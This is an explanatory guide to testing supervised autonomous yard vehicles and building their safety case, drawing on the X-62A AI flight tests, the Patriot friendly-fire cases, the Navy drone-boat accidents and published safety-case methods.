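The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental control software. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began letting machine-learning software fly it. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, a safety system that dates from the 1990s monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that the team did not change this system when it added AI, and that every test was no riskier than a normal F-16 flight.

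The arrangement let engineers change the software quickly. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, quotes an official who said the team could update the AI and fly it again within hours.

In 2023, the AI flew dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming as close as 2,000 feet, and the safety pilots never had to use their switch. This is limited evidence for the AI, because even if all 21 flights had included dogfights, the record would be compatible with pilots needing the switch on 13% of flights. Kohler also does not report how many automatic safety trips occurred, which would show how often the AI approached a limit.

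In autumn 2025, the X-62A practised evading simulated missiles, and the crew took over if the AI exceeded safety parameters, Aerospace America reported. On one flight, the AI turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating in their seats. In April 2026, AI used an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The Air Force and DARPA are now testing other modified F-16s with a human on the loop (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*).

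The X-62A has also served to test a limiter by attacking it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that blends the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The value of λ is close to 0 in safe flight and rises to 1 at the last point from which the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits. Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and airspace. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and airspace limits. Although the paper reports success on all 14 test points, the aircraft exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g because the designers had used a simplified model of how it responds to commands. The limiter also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor.

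The overshoot was harmless in the air, but a similar error in the yard could injure someone. If a protective stop assumes dry braking and triggers at 6.5 metres, it will stop the vehicle more than 3 metres too late when a heavy trailer on wet ground reduces the deceleration to 1.5 m/s². Testers should try to make the protective stop fail in the same way, by taking manual control of a vehicle and driving it at a dummy.

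The X-62A's safety pilots also have more room for error than the yard's supervisor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a similar flight test, includes buffer space in which a safety pilot can recover the aircraft after it crosses a safety boundary. If a yard vehicle passes the point where its protective stop should have halted it, it is already too close for the supervisor to help.

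### When the link fails

Silence on the link can mean that the supervisor sees no problem or that the radio has failed. To tell these apart, the desk can send each vehicle a short "heartbeat" message several times a second. If no valid heartbeat arrives within a set time, the vehicle stops. With a limit of 0.5 seconds and a brake delay of 0.1 seconds, a vehicle at full speed travels 8 metres after the last heartbeat. Raising the limit to 2 seconds increases this distance to 15.5 metres, but brief dropouts then cause fewer unnecessary stops.

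Letting vehicles carry on through short outages is probably more dangerous in the yard than the amount of downtime suggests, because the rows of steel trailers that block radio signals also hide workers. If outages were unrelated to danger, a supervisor who would catch 90% of failures would still catch 89.1% with the link down 1% of the time.

Deliberate jamming could cut the link to all ten vehicles at once. The heartbeat rule would then stop the whole fleet, which prevents the vehicles from moving without supervision but lets an attacker halt the yard's work. This trade-off is acceptable only if every vehicle can stop somewhere safe.

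### Where stopping is dangerous

A stop is the usual minimal risk condition, but *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that this assumes less motion means less risk. The assumption fails if a yard vehicle stops across the gate as a lorry turns in, or stops while its trailer is pressing a worker against a dock. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a vehicle that brakes without assessing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre.

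A stop that was safe at first can also become dangerous as traffic changes. *Automated vehicles* (2026) warns that a remote operator may then have to choose between leaving the vehicle in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. It recommends keeping vehicles out of places where the fallback could be unsafe, even if they can drive there well.

In the yard, the owner can mark the gate, the fire lane and the lorry crossings as places where vehicles should not stop. A vehicle may enter one only if its link is working and there is space on the far side. If the link then fails, the vehicle finishes crossing at low speed before it stops. The protective stop still overrides this rule when a person is in the way. The supervisor also needs a procedure for sending someone to move a stranded vehicle.

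### False stops

Unnecessary stops also take up the supervisor's time. If each of the ten vehicles stops for no reason once an hour, and the supervisor needs three minutes to check and release it, the supervisor spends half of every hour on false stops. A sudden stop can also cause a collision with a lorry following close behind.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that Auto GCAS limits false alarms by waiting until after a human pilot would have acted. A vehicle in the yard has less room to delay its stop. If the protective stop takes an extra second to confirm that it has detected a person, the vehicle travels another 5 metres, which raises its total stopping distance from 6.5 to 11.5 metres. Better sensors or a lower speed would reduce false stops without adding this distance. Testers should count false stops over full shifts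 of normal work, including in rain, and record how long each one lasts.

### Injecting faults

Most of these protections rarely act in normal service, so testers have to cause the faults themselves. The Department of Defense recommends a test interface that can alter sensor readings, inject software faults and override the control software. For the yard, on a closed track with dummies, the tests should include:

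| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Disconnect the radio in mid-move, including between trailers and on a crossing | The vehicle stops within 8 metres, or first clears the crossing |
| Jammed link | Add radio noise inside a shielded enclosure | The vehicle reacts as it does to a lost link |
| Delayed link | Delay the pictures, then the commands, and freeze one picture | The desk shows the picture's age, and the vehicle stops if the delay exceeds the limit |
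| Blinded sensor | Cover it with mud, or repeat its last reading | The vehicle detects the loss and stops |
| Corrupt data | Send impossible values and timestamps that run backwards | The monitor rejects the data and stops the vehicle |
| Failed driving software | Freeze it while it is commanding acceleration | Both the supervisor's stop and the protective stop still work |
| False command | Send a forged "release" to a stopped vehicle | The vehicle stays still and alerts the desk |

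A frozen picture needs special care because an empty row looks the same on a frozen screen as on a live one. Robohub reports that testing commonly reveals faults such as old data and clocks that run backwards.

A forged release is more dangerous than a forged stop because it can set a vehicle moving beside a worker. Testers should send the vehicle a release without a valid digital signature, a recording of a genuine release, and a release meant for another vehicle. They should also send a properly signed command to drive towards a dummy, because an attacker who took over the control desk could do the same. The protective stop should halt the vehicle whoever sent the command.

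Faults can also occur together. A storm might cut the link and blind a sensor in the same minute, so testers should repeat the most important tests with two faults at once. Varying the place, speed and load will usually reveal more than repeating the same test, because a simple timer that works once will probably work again under the same conditions.

A monitor can guard only against dangers that its sensors can detect and its designers have specified. If the yard's protective stop measures only the gap in front of the vehicle, it will not prevent a trailer from swinging sideways into a worker on a tight turn. The vehicle could pass every test in the table and still have this fault. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the monitor's thresholds and rules come from earlier testing and verification, so a danger nobody found at that stage has no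 threshold.

The owner should therefore check that each listed hazard has a sensor that can detect it and a limit that triggers a stop. If either is missing, the yard depends on the supervisor. If the hazard can also appear less than 16.5 metres ahead of a vehicle at full speed, the supervisor cannot help either, and the owner needs a fence, a lower speed limit or a rule that keeps people and vehicles apart.

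## Testing in realistic conditions, from simulation to field trials

The supervisor, the stop control and the driving software can each pass their own tests and still fail together. For example, frequent false stops could leave the supervisor no time to watch the rest of the yard. Testers can find such problems only by running the whole system, and they should start in settings where a failure can't hurt anyone.

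### The sequence of test settings

Later settings generally cost more and expose more people, so testers should use them only for questions that the earlier ones can't answer.

| Setting | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Formal analysis | That a model of the software obeys a rule in every case the model covers | Whether the model matches the vehicle |
| Simulation | How the software behaves in thousands of scenes, including ones too dangerous to stage | Faults in anything the simulator leaves out, such as mud on a lens |
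| Hardware in the loop (the vehicle's real computers, connected to a simulated yard) | Timing faults, overloaded processors, mismatched messages | Real sensing and tyre grip |
| Closed course | How a real vehicle detects dummies, brakes and responds to faults | What people do when nobody has given them a script |
| Running silently alongside a human driver | How often the software misses people in real traffic | Where the software's own decisions would have led |
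| Supervised field trial | How the whole arrangement copes with real work | Very rare failures, or complacency that takes months to develop |
| Limited service | Wear, changing seasons and changing habits | Anything outside the limits on the service |

Formal analysis can cover every case. For example, a proof that a latched stop never releases by itself holds for every possible sequence of messages, including those no tester would think to try.

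In silent running, a person drives a yard tractor that carries the vehicle's sensors and software. The software computes what it would do but can't control the tractor, and testers look for moments when it would have driven on towards someone. The method adds little danger, but it can't show what would have happened after the software's choice differed from the driver's. For example, if the software would have braked three seconds before the driver did, the rest of the recording shows a situation that would not have arisen with the software in control.

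Testers can also combine real equipment and people with simulated ones, an approach the Department of Defense recommends as "live, virtual, and constructive testing". For example, while a real vehicle drives on an empty track, testers could insert a simulated worker into its sensor data and have the worker run into its path. This would test the real brakes and tyres, but not the sensors.

A developer will find much more published help with simulation than a buyer will find with a field trial. In *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) surveyed 247 papers on testing robots. They counted 43 that focused on simulation, 13 on real-world testing and only six on acceptance tests, in which a buyer checks whether a system meets the buyer's needs. The counts are rough, since pairs of reviewers who screened the same 60 titles agreed on only half of them, and they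 cover published research rather than what companies do.

### How a simulator earns credit

A simulation predicts how the real robot will behave, and it may be right about one part of a task and wrong about the next. *Physical AI* gives an example in which engineers use a robot's logs and a scan to rebuild a scene with a drawer in simulation. The simulated robot approaches the drawer as the real one did, but opens it without the difficulty the real one had. Chur and colleagues list friction, sensor noise and the way materials deform among the things simulators reproduce poorly.

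A simulator is credible if it accurately predicts the results of real trials before they are run. To check this, testers choose the conditions, run the simulation and give the predictions to someone outside the team. They then run the real trials and report the prediction error for each condition. The predictions come first because engineers who have seen the real results can adjust the simulator to match them.

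Suppose the yard's testers predict how far away the vehicle will detect a dummy, then measure it on a closed course:

| Dummy | Predicted | Measured | Prediction minus measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, daylight | 40 m | 44 m | −4 m |
| Standing, dusk | 32 m | 35 m | −3 m |
| Crouching, daylight | 27 m | 29 m | −2 m |
| Crouching, dusk | 23 m | 14 m | +9 m |

The simulator overstates the detection distance by 9 metres in the most dangerous condition. A summary would hide this, because the average error is zero and the correlation is 0.95. At 14 metres, the driving software can still brake for the worker, but a supervisor, who needs 16.5 metres, can no longer help if the software fails to brake. The simulator's results are therefore credible only for the first three conditions.

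Robotics papers often report only the correlation between simulated and real results. This is a particular problem with learned simulators, which are neural networks that generate video of what would happen after each of the robot's actions. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes one that ranked eight robot policies in nearly the same order as a leaderboard of real trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports its correlation with that leaderboard as 0.989. A high correlation helps a developer choose between versions, but a buyer needs to know how often the chosen version fails. The correlation would be perfect even if all eight policies scored exactly ten percentage points too high in simulation.

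Simulators do sometimes overstate how well a robot performs. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared policies in simulation and reality from 20 matched starting positions on each of four tasks. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly, but the simulated scores were slightly higher. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other learned simulators tended to show failed grasps as successes, most noticeably for robots that usually failed. Its own simulator cut the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but these errors were measured against a second simulator and could differ when measured against a real robot.

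*When the World Is the Test Suite* recommends that every report state how many paired real trials exist, if any. A buyer should ask for this number before looking at any simulated success rate.

### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Paired trials can also correct a simulator's bias. Testers run the same scenes in simulation and reality, then many more in simulation alone. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

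real average ≈ average of all simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) in the paired runs

Suppose the yard's vehicle takes an average of 6.2 metres to stop in 2,000 simulated runs. In 60 paired runs, the real vehicle takes an average of 0.5 metres more than the simulated one. Adding this difference gives a corrected estimate of 6.7 metres.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* tested this approach with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The researchers made a digital model of each object from a photograph. They tested one policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, on the other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get an interval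 this narrow from real trials alone. For a second, more general policy, it needed over 20% fewer.

The researchers then left out the hardest of four starting positions for the second policy. The correlation between simulated and real scores fell from 0.59 to about −0.05, and the simulations no longer helped. The robot and simulator had not changed, so the simulator's value depended on which conditions the researchers included. They had also tuned the simulated lighting to maximize the robot's performance. The paired trials correct for any bias this caused, but without them the tuning could have made the robot seem better than it was.

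Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, report a much larger saving for cars. They estimated how close a car came, on average, to the nearest other vehicle at intersections. Using 138 paired real and simulated episodes and 781 more in simulation, they matched the precision of an estimate from 807 real episodes. Their simulator rebuilt scenes from recorded drives, and its results had a correlation of 0.995 with real results. For a four-legged robot's speed control, the correlation was only 0.07, and adding 400 simulated runs to 200 paired ones made almost no difference.

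These results fit a simple formula. If simulated runs are unlimited and their correlation with reality is ρ, each real trial is worth about 1/(1 − ρ²) trials without simulation. That is 5.3 trials at a correlation of 0.9, 1.6 at 0.6, and barely more than one at 0.07. Confidence intervals that hold exactly for small samples gain less than the formula predicts. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* warns that the alternative, the control variates method used by Luo and colleagues, can produce intervals that are too narrow when there are few real trials.

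All of this concerns averages, which are of limited use for safety. A car that keeps an average of 10 metres from other vehicles may still hit one occasionally. If the yard's driving software fails once in 1,000 hours, 60 short paired runs will almost certainly contain no failure, so they can't show whether the simulator reproduces failures correctly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that testers must examine extreme results and known types of failure separately. The yard can use paired trials to estimate stopping distances, but it still needs the 299 real trials to support the claim that the protective stop works 99% of the time.

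### Covering the scenarios and searching for failures

The yard has 18 combinations of light, ground and worker posture. Adding the trailer's load (empty or full), the vehicle's direction (forwards or reversing) and radio traffic (quiet or busy) raises the number to 144. Testers can run all of them many times in a simulator but not on a test track.

Nine well-chosen runs can include every *pair* of values at least once, such as dusk with a crouching worker, or wet ground with a full trailer. This efficiently finds faults that two conditions cause together. It can miss faults that need three conditions, and one run per pair gives very little information about how often a fault occurs.

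An algorithm can also choose the next real trial from the results so far. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this for camera viewpoint, table height and object position, with a limit of 100 trials, to estimate a policy's performance across all the conditions without trying each one.

Testers looking for failures should concentrate on the boundary between success and failure. Suppose a simulated vehicle at full speed stops in time for a worker who appears 10 metres ahead, but not for one who appears at 5 metres. The testers try 7.5 metres next and keep halving the remaining interval, which locates the boundary to within 4 centimetres after seven runs. On the closed course, they then place dummies at distances just above and below it. If the real vehicle needs an extra metre to stop, it could hit a worker at a distance the simulator showed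 to be safe.

Halving works for one variable, but for several, testers can use Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far and chooses the next scenario to test from those where a failure looks likely or the model's predictions are least certain. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) applies the technique to automated driving.

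If a search finds 40 failures in 500 simulated runs, that doesn't mean the vehicle will fail 8% of the time, because the search favors scenarios likely to cause failures. To estimate the risk, testers have to weight each kind of failure by how often its conditions arise in the yard. A search that finds no failures is evidence only about the scenarios it could choose from. If the simulator has no crouching workers, for example, the search can't find a failure that involves one.

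In adversarial testing, people direct the search for failures. These testers should not have designed the vehicle, and they should get credit for each failure they cause. In the yard, they might walk a dummy behind a large sheet of cardboard, park a lorry so that its mirror dazzles a camera, or cut in front of vehicles they have learned will always give way, as lorry drivers in a hurry will soon learn to do.

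### What makes a trial realistic

A realistic trial includes the conditions most likely to make the arrangement fail in service. The most important condition is that ordinary users take part. In the yard, these include the supervisors on the normal roster and the people who couple trailers, some of them agency workers who started that week.

The trial should also use ordinary equipment, such as vehicles with scratched lenses and half-worn brakes rather than ones fresh from the factory. It should take place in rain, low sun and dusk, and during the busiest hour for radio traffic, when drivers' phones and a neighbouring warehouse interfere with the yard's network. All ten vehicles have to run together, because vehicles tested one at a time cannot block each other's paths or compete for the supervisor's attention. Where there is an opponent, such as an enemy force or a thief with a radio jammer,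 someone needs to play that part and be free to surprise the testers.

### Patriot in 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, although the system performed well in its main job of stopping ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The Board judged that the Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions.

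The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several weaknesses combined. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at night. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly by answering a coded radio query, wasn't working, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them.

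The crew's screen showed a Tornado aircraft as a missile coming straight at them, and they followed their rules and fired. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a limited view of the air traffic around them. Their equipment also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

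The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how the Patriot programme dealt with human performance, gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably better for the whole decision, since the inquiry had the witness statements and Hawley mentions his figure in passing. Either way, the crew had little time to doubt a system that the Army had trained them to trust.

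Hawley reports that a series of earlier operational tests had found the software misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Later software updates did not fully fix the problem, and the findings were never incorporated into operator training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but no one had tested whether they could. Training relied on routine drills, and the British inquiry found that it had not focused on recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board also reported that the identification system had performed poorly in many exercises.

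According to SpaceNews, Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, responded that the Board's report confirmed the system had performed as designed. If so, the Patriot passed verification but still failed validation, because its design didn't suit the airspace it was defending.

Two of the 11 engagements by American batteries (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Measured against the 41,000 sorties flown, the rate was about one shootdown in 20,000, and no test programme could fly enough aircraft past a battery to observe that. Testers could still have staged the conditions by flying one aircraft with a dead transponder down towards a battery that had lost contact with its headquarters. That exact combination is easier to name in hindsight, but exercises had already exposed the identification problem. The yard's testers should likewise stage combinations of known weaknesses.

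In 2006, the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the faults. Hawley reports that the crews completed their training events without reaching the required performance, and that conditions likely to cause friendly fire were still too frequent during the test. The request to release the software mostly ignored these problems. A realistic trial is of little use if its pass criteria leave out the operators' performance.

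### The US Navy's drone boats in 2025

On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing uncrewed boats out of a Californian harbour for a US Navy test. One uncrewed boat started its engine, accelerated past its support boat and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command", but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

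Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026; excerpted on the blog Isegoria, 2026) gives a fuller account. An operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the drone boat out of autonomous mode. The software then tried to keep 80 metres from every other object while the boat was still roped to its tow. The captain had no way to take control. The drone turned back towards the capsized boat, and another captain steered his own vessel between the drone and the man in the water. A third boat picked him up unharmed. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

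The following month, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat came from Saronic and the other from BlackSea Technologies. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and published them with its report, which Pakistan's Dawn newspaper carried as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025).

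Reuters attributes both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. Its source was one anonymous person with direct knowledge, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The cause of the June accident is therefore better established than the cause of the July one. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product and that the operator who made the mistake in June did not work for the company.

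There had also been trouble in May, when more than a dozen drone boats failed during a Navy exercise and sailors warned of possible loss of life, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Loizos (2025) in *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. The Navy has continued to invest, ordering 30 larger uncrewed vessels in September 2026, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*.

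Tests are supposed to uncover faults, and a collision between two empty boats can reveal one without endangering anyone aboard. The June accident is harder to defend because it endangered someone before the test had begun. A rule about keeping 80 metres away is sensible at sea but dangerous when a vehicle is under tow, so the yard's trial plan has to cover unloading, charging, towing and repairs as well as normal work. Anyone who tows a vehicle should first disconnect its drive by hand, so that no message from the control room can start it. When one vehicle stops unexpectedly, the others nearby should slow down until the supervisor has checked where it is.

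### Protecting bystanders

A realistic trial needs people nearby, and the workers in the yard may reasonably object that they never agreed to be part of an experiment. The owner should tell them what will happen, let them opt out without losing pay, and give everyone in the trial area a way to stop the vehicles. But skipping the trial wouldn't protect the workers, because they would then have to work near an untested system on its first day of operation, with all ten vehicles running.

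The owner can limit the danger by basing people's exposure on earlier test results. Nobody needs to stand in front of a vehicle until its protective stop has passed tests with dummies. The first trials with people should also be slow. A vehicle making a protective stop travels 0.9 metres before coming to rest from 1.5 metres per second, compared with 6.5 metres from full speed.

Ending the trial at the first hazardous failure limits the danger further. If the protective stop catches 99% of hazardous failures, the chance that this one gets past it is about 1%. Worse driving software doesn't raise that chance, because it only makes the trial end sooner. Each new attempt after a repair adds at most another 1%, so the owner should also limit the number of attempts.

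The calculation assumes that the 99% figure holds in the yard as well as on the track, and that someone recognises the failure before another vehicle fails. After every protective stop, the vehicle should therefore stay paused until a tester has looked at the recording. If a person was in danger, the whole fleet should stop.

### A trial plan for the freight yard

The plan assumes that the owner relies on a 99% protective stop and treats the supervisor as an extra margin.

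| Step | People exposed | Pass criteria | What stops the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation and hardware in the loop | Nobody | All 144 combinations run, with no unexplained collision | A collision that engineers can't explain |
| 2. Closed course, with dummies | Nobody in a vehicle's path | 299 protective stops in a row, every injected fault handled, and simulator error under 2 metres in each condition that relies on simulation | A missed stop or an unsafe response to a fault |
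| 3. Silent running on human-driven tractors | Nobody beyond normal traffic | 1,000 hours in which the software would never have driven on towards a person | Equipment that distracts the driver or affects the tractor |
| 4. One vehicle at 1.5 m/s in a fenced row, with an attendant on board | The attendant and a few trained volunteers | 100 hours without a hazardous failure | Any hazardous failure, contact with a person or loss of a stop control |
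| 5. Three vehicles at full speed with attendants, then all ten without | Yard staff and visiting drivers | 3,700 vehicle-hours without a hazardous failure, at the required number of trailer moves per shift | As in step 4, plus weather outside the claim, or a lost link that doesn't trigger the fallback |
| 6. Limited service on one shift | The same people, for longer | Six months within the limits on false stops, requests for help and missed staged failures | As in step 5 |

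Step 5 lasts 3,700 hours instead of 3,000 because the first attempt may use only half of the permitted 5% chance of a false pass. If the first attempt fails, the developer repairs the fault, repeats the earlier steps that the repair could affect, and starts again with a target of 4,400 hours. Software that averages one hazardous failure per 10,000 hours has a 69% chance of passing the first time, so the developer should aim for at least that reliability before the trial begins.

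The hours in step 4 don't count towards the 3,700, because a vehicle that is safe at walking pace may not be safe at full speed. When an attendant brakes in step 5, nobody can see what the vehicle would have done next. Engineers can replay the recording in simulation, but only in conditions for which the simulator has been validated. In other conditions, they should count the episode as a hazardous failure.

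At the yard's normal working hours, step 5 takes about six and a half weeks if three vehicles run for the first 1,100 hours and ten run for the rest. It should start in autumn, when dusk falls during busy shifts, and include at least 400 vehicle-hours at dusk and 400 in rain. Running 400 hours without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below one per 133 hours, so most of the evidence about crouching workers at dusk still has to come from the closed course. The supervisors' trials with staged failures can run at the duplicate desks during the same weeks.

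The owner should sign the plan before step 1 and name one person who can halt the trial without asking anyone. That person shouldn't be the project manager, whose deadline gives them a reason to call a hazardous failure a false alarm.

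## Building the safety case and testing its weak points

By now the yard's owner has a log of test drives, a set of dummy trials, timings for the stop control and scores for ten supervisors. Each result supports only a small claim. For example, 299 successful stops are not evidence that the hazard list is complete. A safety case combines the results into one argument, so readers can see which conclusions rest on tests and which on assumptions.

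Safety cases spread after industrial disasters. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces them to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

### Claims, evidence and context

A safety case starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support directly. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump, where the top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Statements of context define the terms. A design document identifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The strategy is to take the hazards one at a time, which gives separate sub-claims for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

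Two notations are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws claims as rectangles, strategies as parallelograms and evidence as circles, with context and assumptions attached at the side. Claims-Arguments-Evidence puts an argument between each claim and its support to explain why the support is enough. Writing that explanation down matters more than which notation the author chooses. In the yard, for example, trials with dummies support a claim about workers only if the dummies look like people to the sensors. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1950s account of reasoning underlies both notations, called such a link a *warrant*. Engineers easily leave the warrant out because it seems obvious to whoever ran the trials.

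Hawkins recommends keeping the risk argument separate from the confidence and operational arguments. The risk argument covers whatever directly prevents harm, such as the protective stop. Confidence arguments give reasons to believe the evidence, such as the calibration of the timing equipment. Operational arguments cover what people must keep doing while the robot is in service, such as cleaning the sensors. Mixing the three makes the main argument hard to find among supporting details such as staff qualifications.

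### What standards and regulators require

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American standards body UL first published in 2020, makes the safety case its central requirement. It lists topics for the case to cover and common pitfalls, and requires measurements that show whether the claims still hold in service. It does not prescribe specific tests or set a pass mark. Because the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, a buyer has to read the safety case's top claim as well as the certificate.

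The University of York publishes two more detailed methods, both co-written by Hawkins. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) covers a single learned component, such as the yard's person detector. Its six stages cover the component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. Developers first have to turn a requirement on the vehicle into one on the component. For example, "the vehicle stops for a crouching worker at dusk" might become "the detector reports a crouching person 10 metres away within 0.2 seconds". They also have to verify the component on data that the people training it have not seen.

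SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments, 2022) covers the whole system in eight stages and can incorporate an AMLAS argument. One stage deals with what happens when the system leaves its intended conditions. In the yard, this would mean showing that the vehicles stop safely if fog comes in during a shift.

California's 2026 rules define a safety case as the manufacturer's structured argument, with relevant evidence, that its engineering has kept the automated driving system from posing an unreasonable risk. The California DMV lists five kinds of evidence:

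- functional safety, which concerns hazards that arise when something breaks
- safety of the intended function, which concerns hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a camera that low sun dazzles
- AI safety, which concerns risks peculiar to machine learning
- cybersecurity
- operational safety

The manufacturer must also address 14 topics, including maintenance, remote operations, misuse and incident response. During drafting, the California DMV removed "completed" from its definition of a safety case, because manufacturers must keep refining the case while the system is in use. The DMV also asks manufacturers to describe how the evidence supports the case rather than submit all of it. A description is quicker to read, but a reviewer who sees only the description cannot find mistakes in the test logs.

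### What Waymo and Aurora have published

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a new release of its driving system. One compares the system's collision avoidance with that of a modelled driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. It uses a model because accident statistics for attentive drivers are lacking. Another covers pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately, so that a good overall record cannot hide a bad one around people on foot. A third counts improper stops and strandings.

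The paper gives no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues also think it is currently impossible to combine the risks from every source into one figure, so Waymo's reviewers weigh the results of different methods together. The yard's owner has a single figure only because the calculation is limited to errors by the driving software that two safeguards miss. It leaves out much else, such as the risk that a trailer rolls away after someone uncouples it.

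Waymo distinguishes its *safety framework*, the methods and rules by which it approves each release, from its *safety case*, which documents those methods and assesses whether they work. This approach suits a company that updates its software often. A buyer needs something more specific, because the owner of a yard will run one release in one place.

*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026), Waymo's latest publication on the subject, scores every claim twice, once for whether a process exists and once for whether staff have applied it. It scores the quality of the evidence separately. In the yard, a well-written procedure for testing supervisors would get a high score for the process even if only three of the ten supervisors had taken the test. Schnelle and colleagues call the method a starting point and intend it mainly for internal decisions. Even a perfect score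 would not show how often the vehicles fail.

Aurora publishes the claims in its safety case framework. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the first version, in 2021, set out the top four levels of the framework and covered testing with and without a person in the cab. In its driverless safety report, Aurora (2025) describes the claims as those needed to assert that its vehicles are "acceptably safe" on public roads. The framework applies across the whole company and from product planning to decommissioning. A buyer can use it as a checklist of what a developer has to establish, but also needs the evidence to judge whether the developer has done so.

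### The freight yard's case

The owner's first draft follows the way the yard divided its target:

- Top claim: in the stated domain, ten vehicles with one supervisor cause at most one injury-capable event per 100,000 vehicle-hours.
- Context: the operational design domain, the supervisor's role and the hazard list.
- Strategy: multiply the rate of hazardous failures by the share that each safeguard misses.
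- Assumption: the safeguards fail independently.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence might not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The driving software causes at most one hazardous failure per 1,000 vehicle-hours | Supervised field trial, silent running, and simulation where real trials have confirmed it | The trial covered one autumn, and the software may have changed since |
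| Protective stop | It catches at least 90% of those failures | Stops in front of dummies, and injected faults | Dummies may be easier to detect than workers |
| Supervisor | The supervisor stops at least 90% of the rest in time | Staged failures during full shifts, and timings of the whole chain from screen to brakes | Staged failures may be easier to notice than real ones |

The multiplication depends on an assumption of independence that no test supports. The table still makes the case look solid, because every branch has tests under it. GSN allows an author to attach an assumption without evidence, so this assumption is also the easiest line to skip.

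### Looking for defeaters

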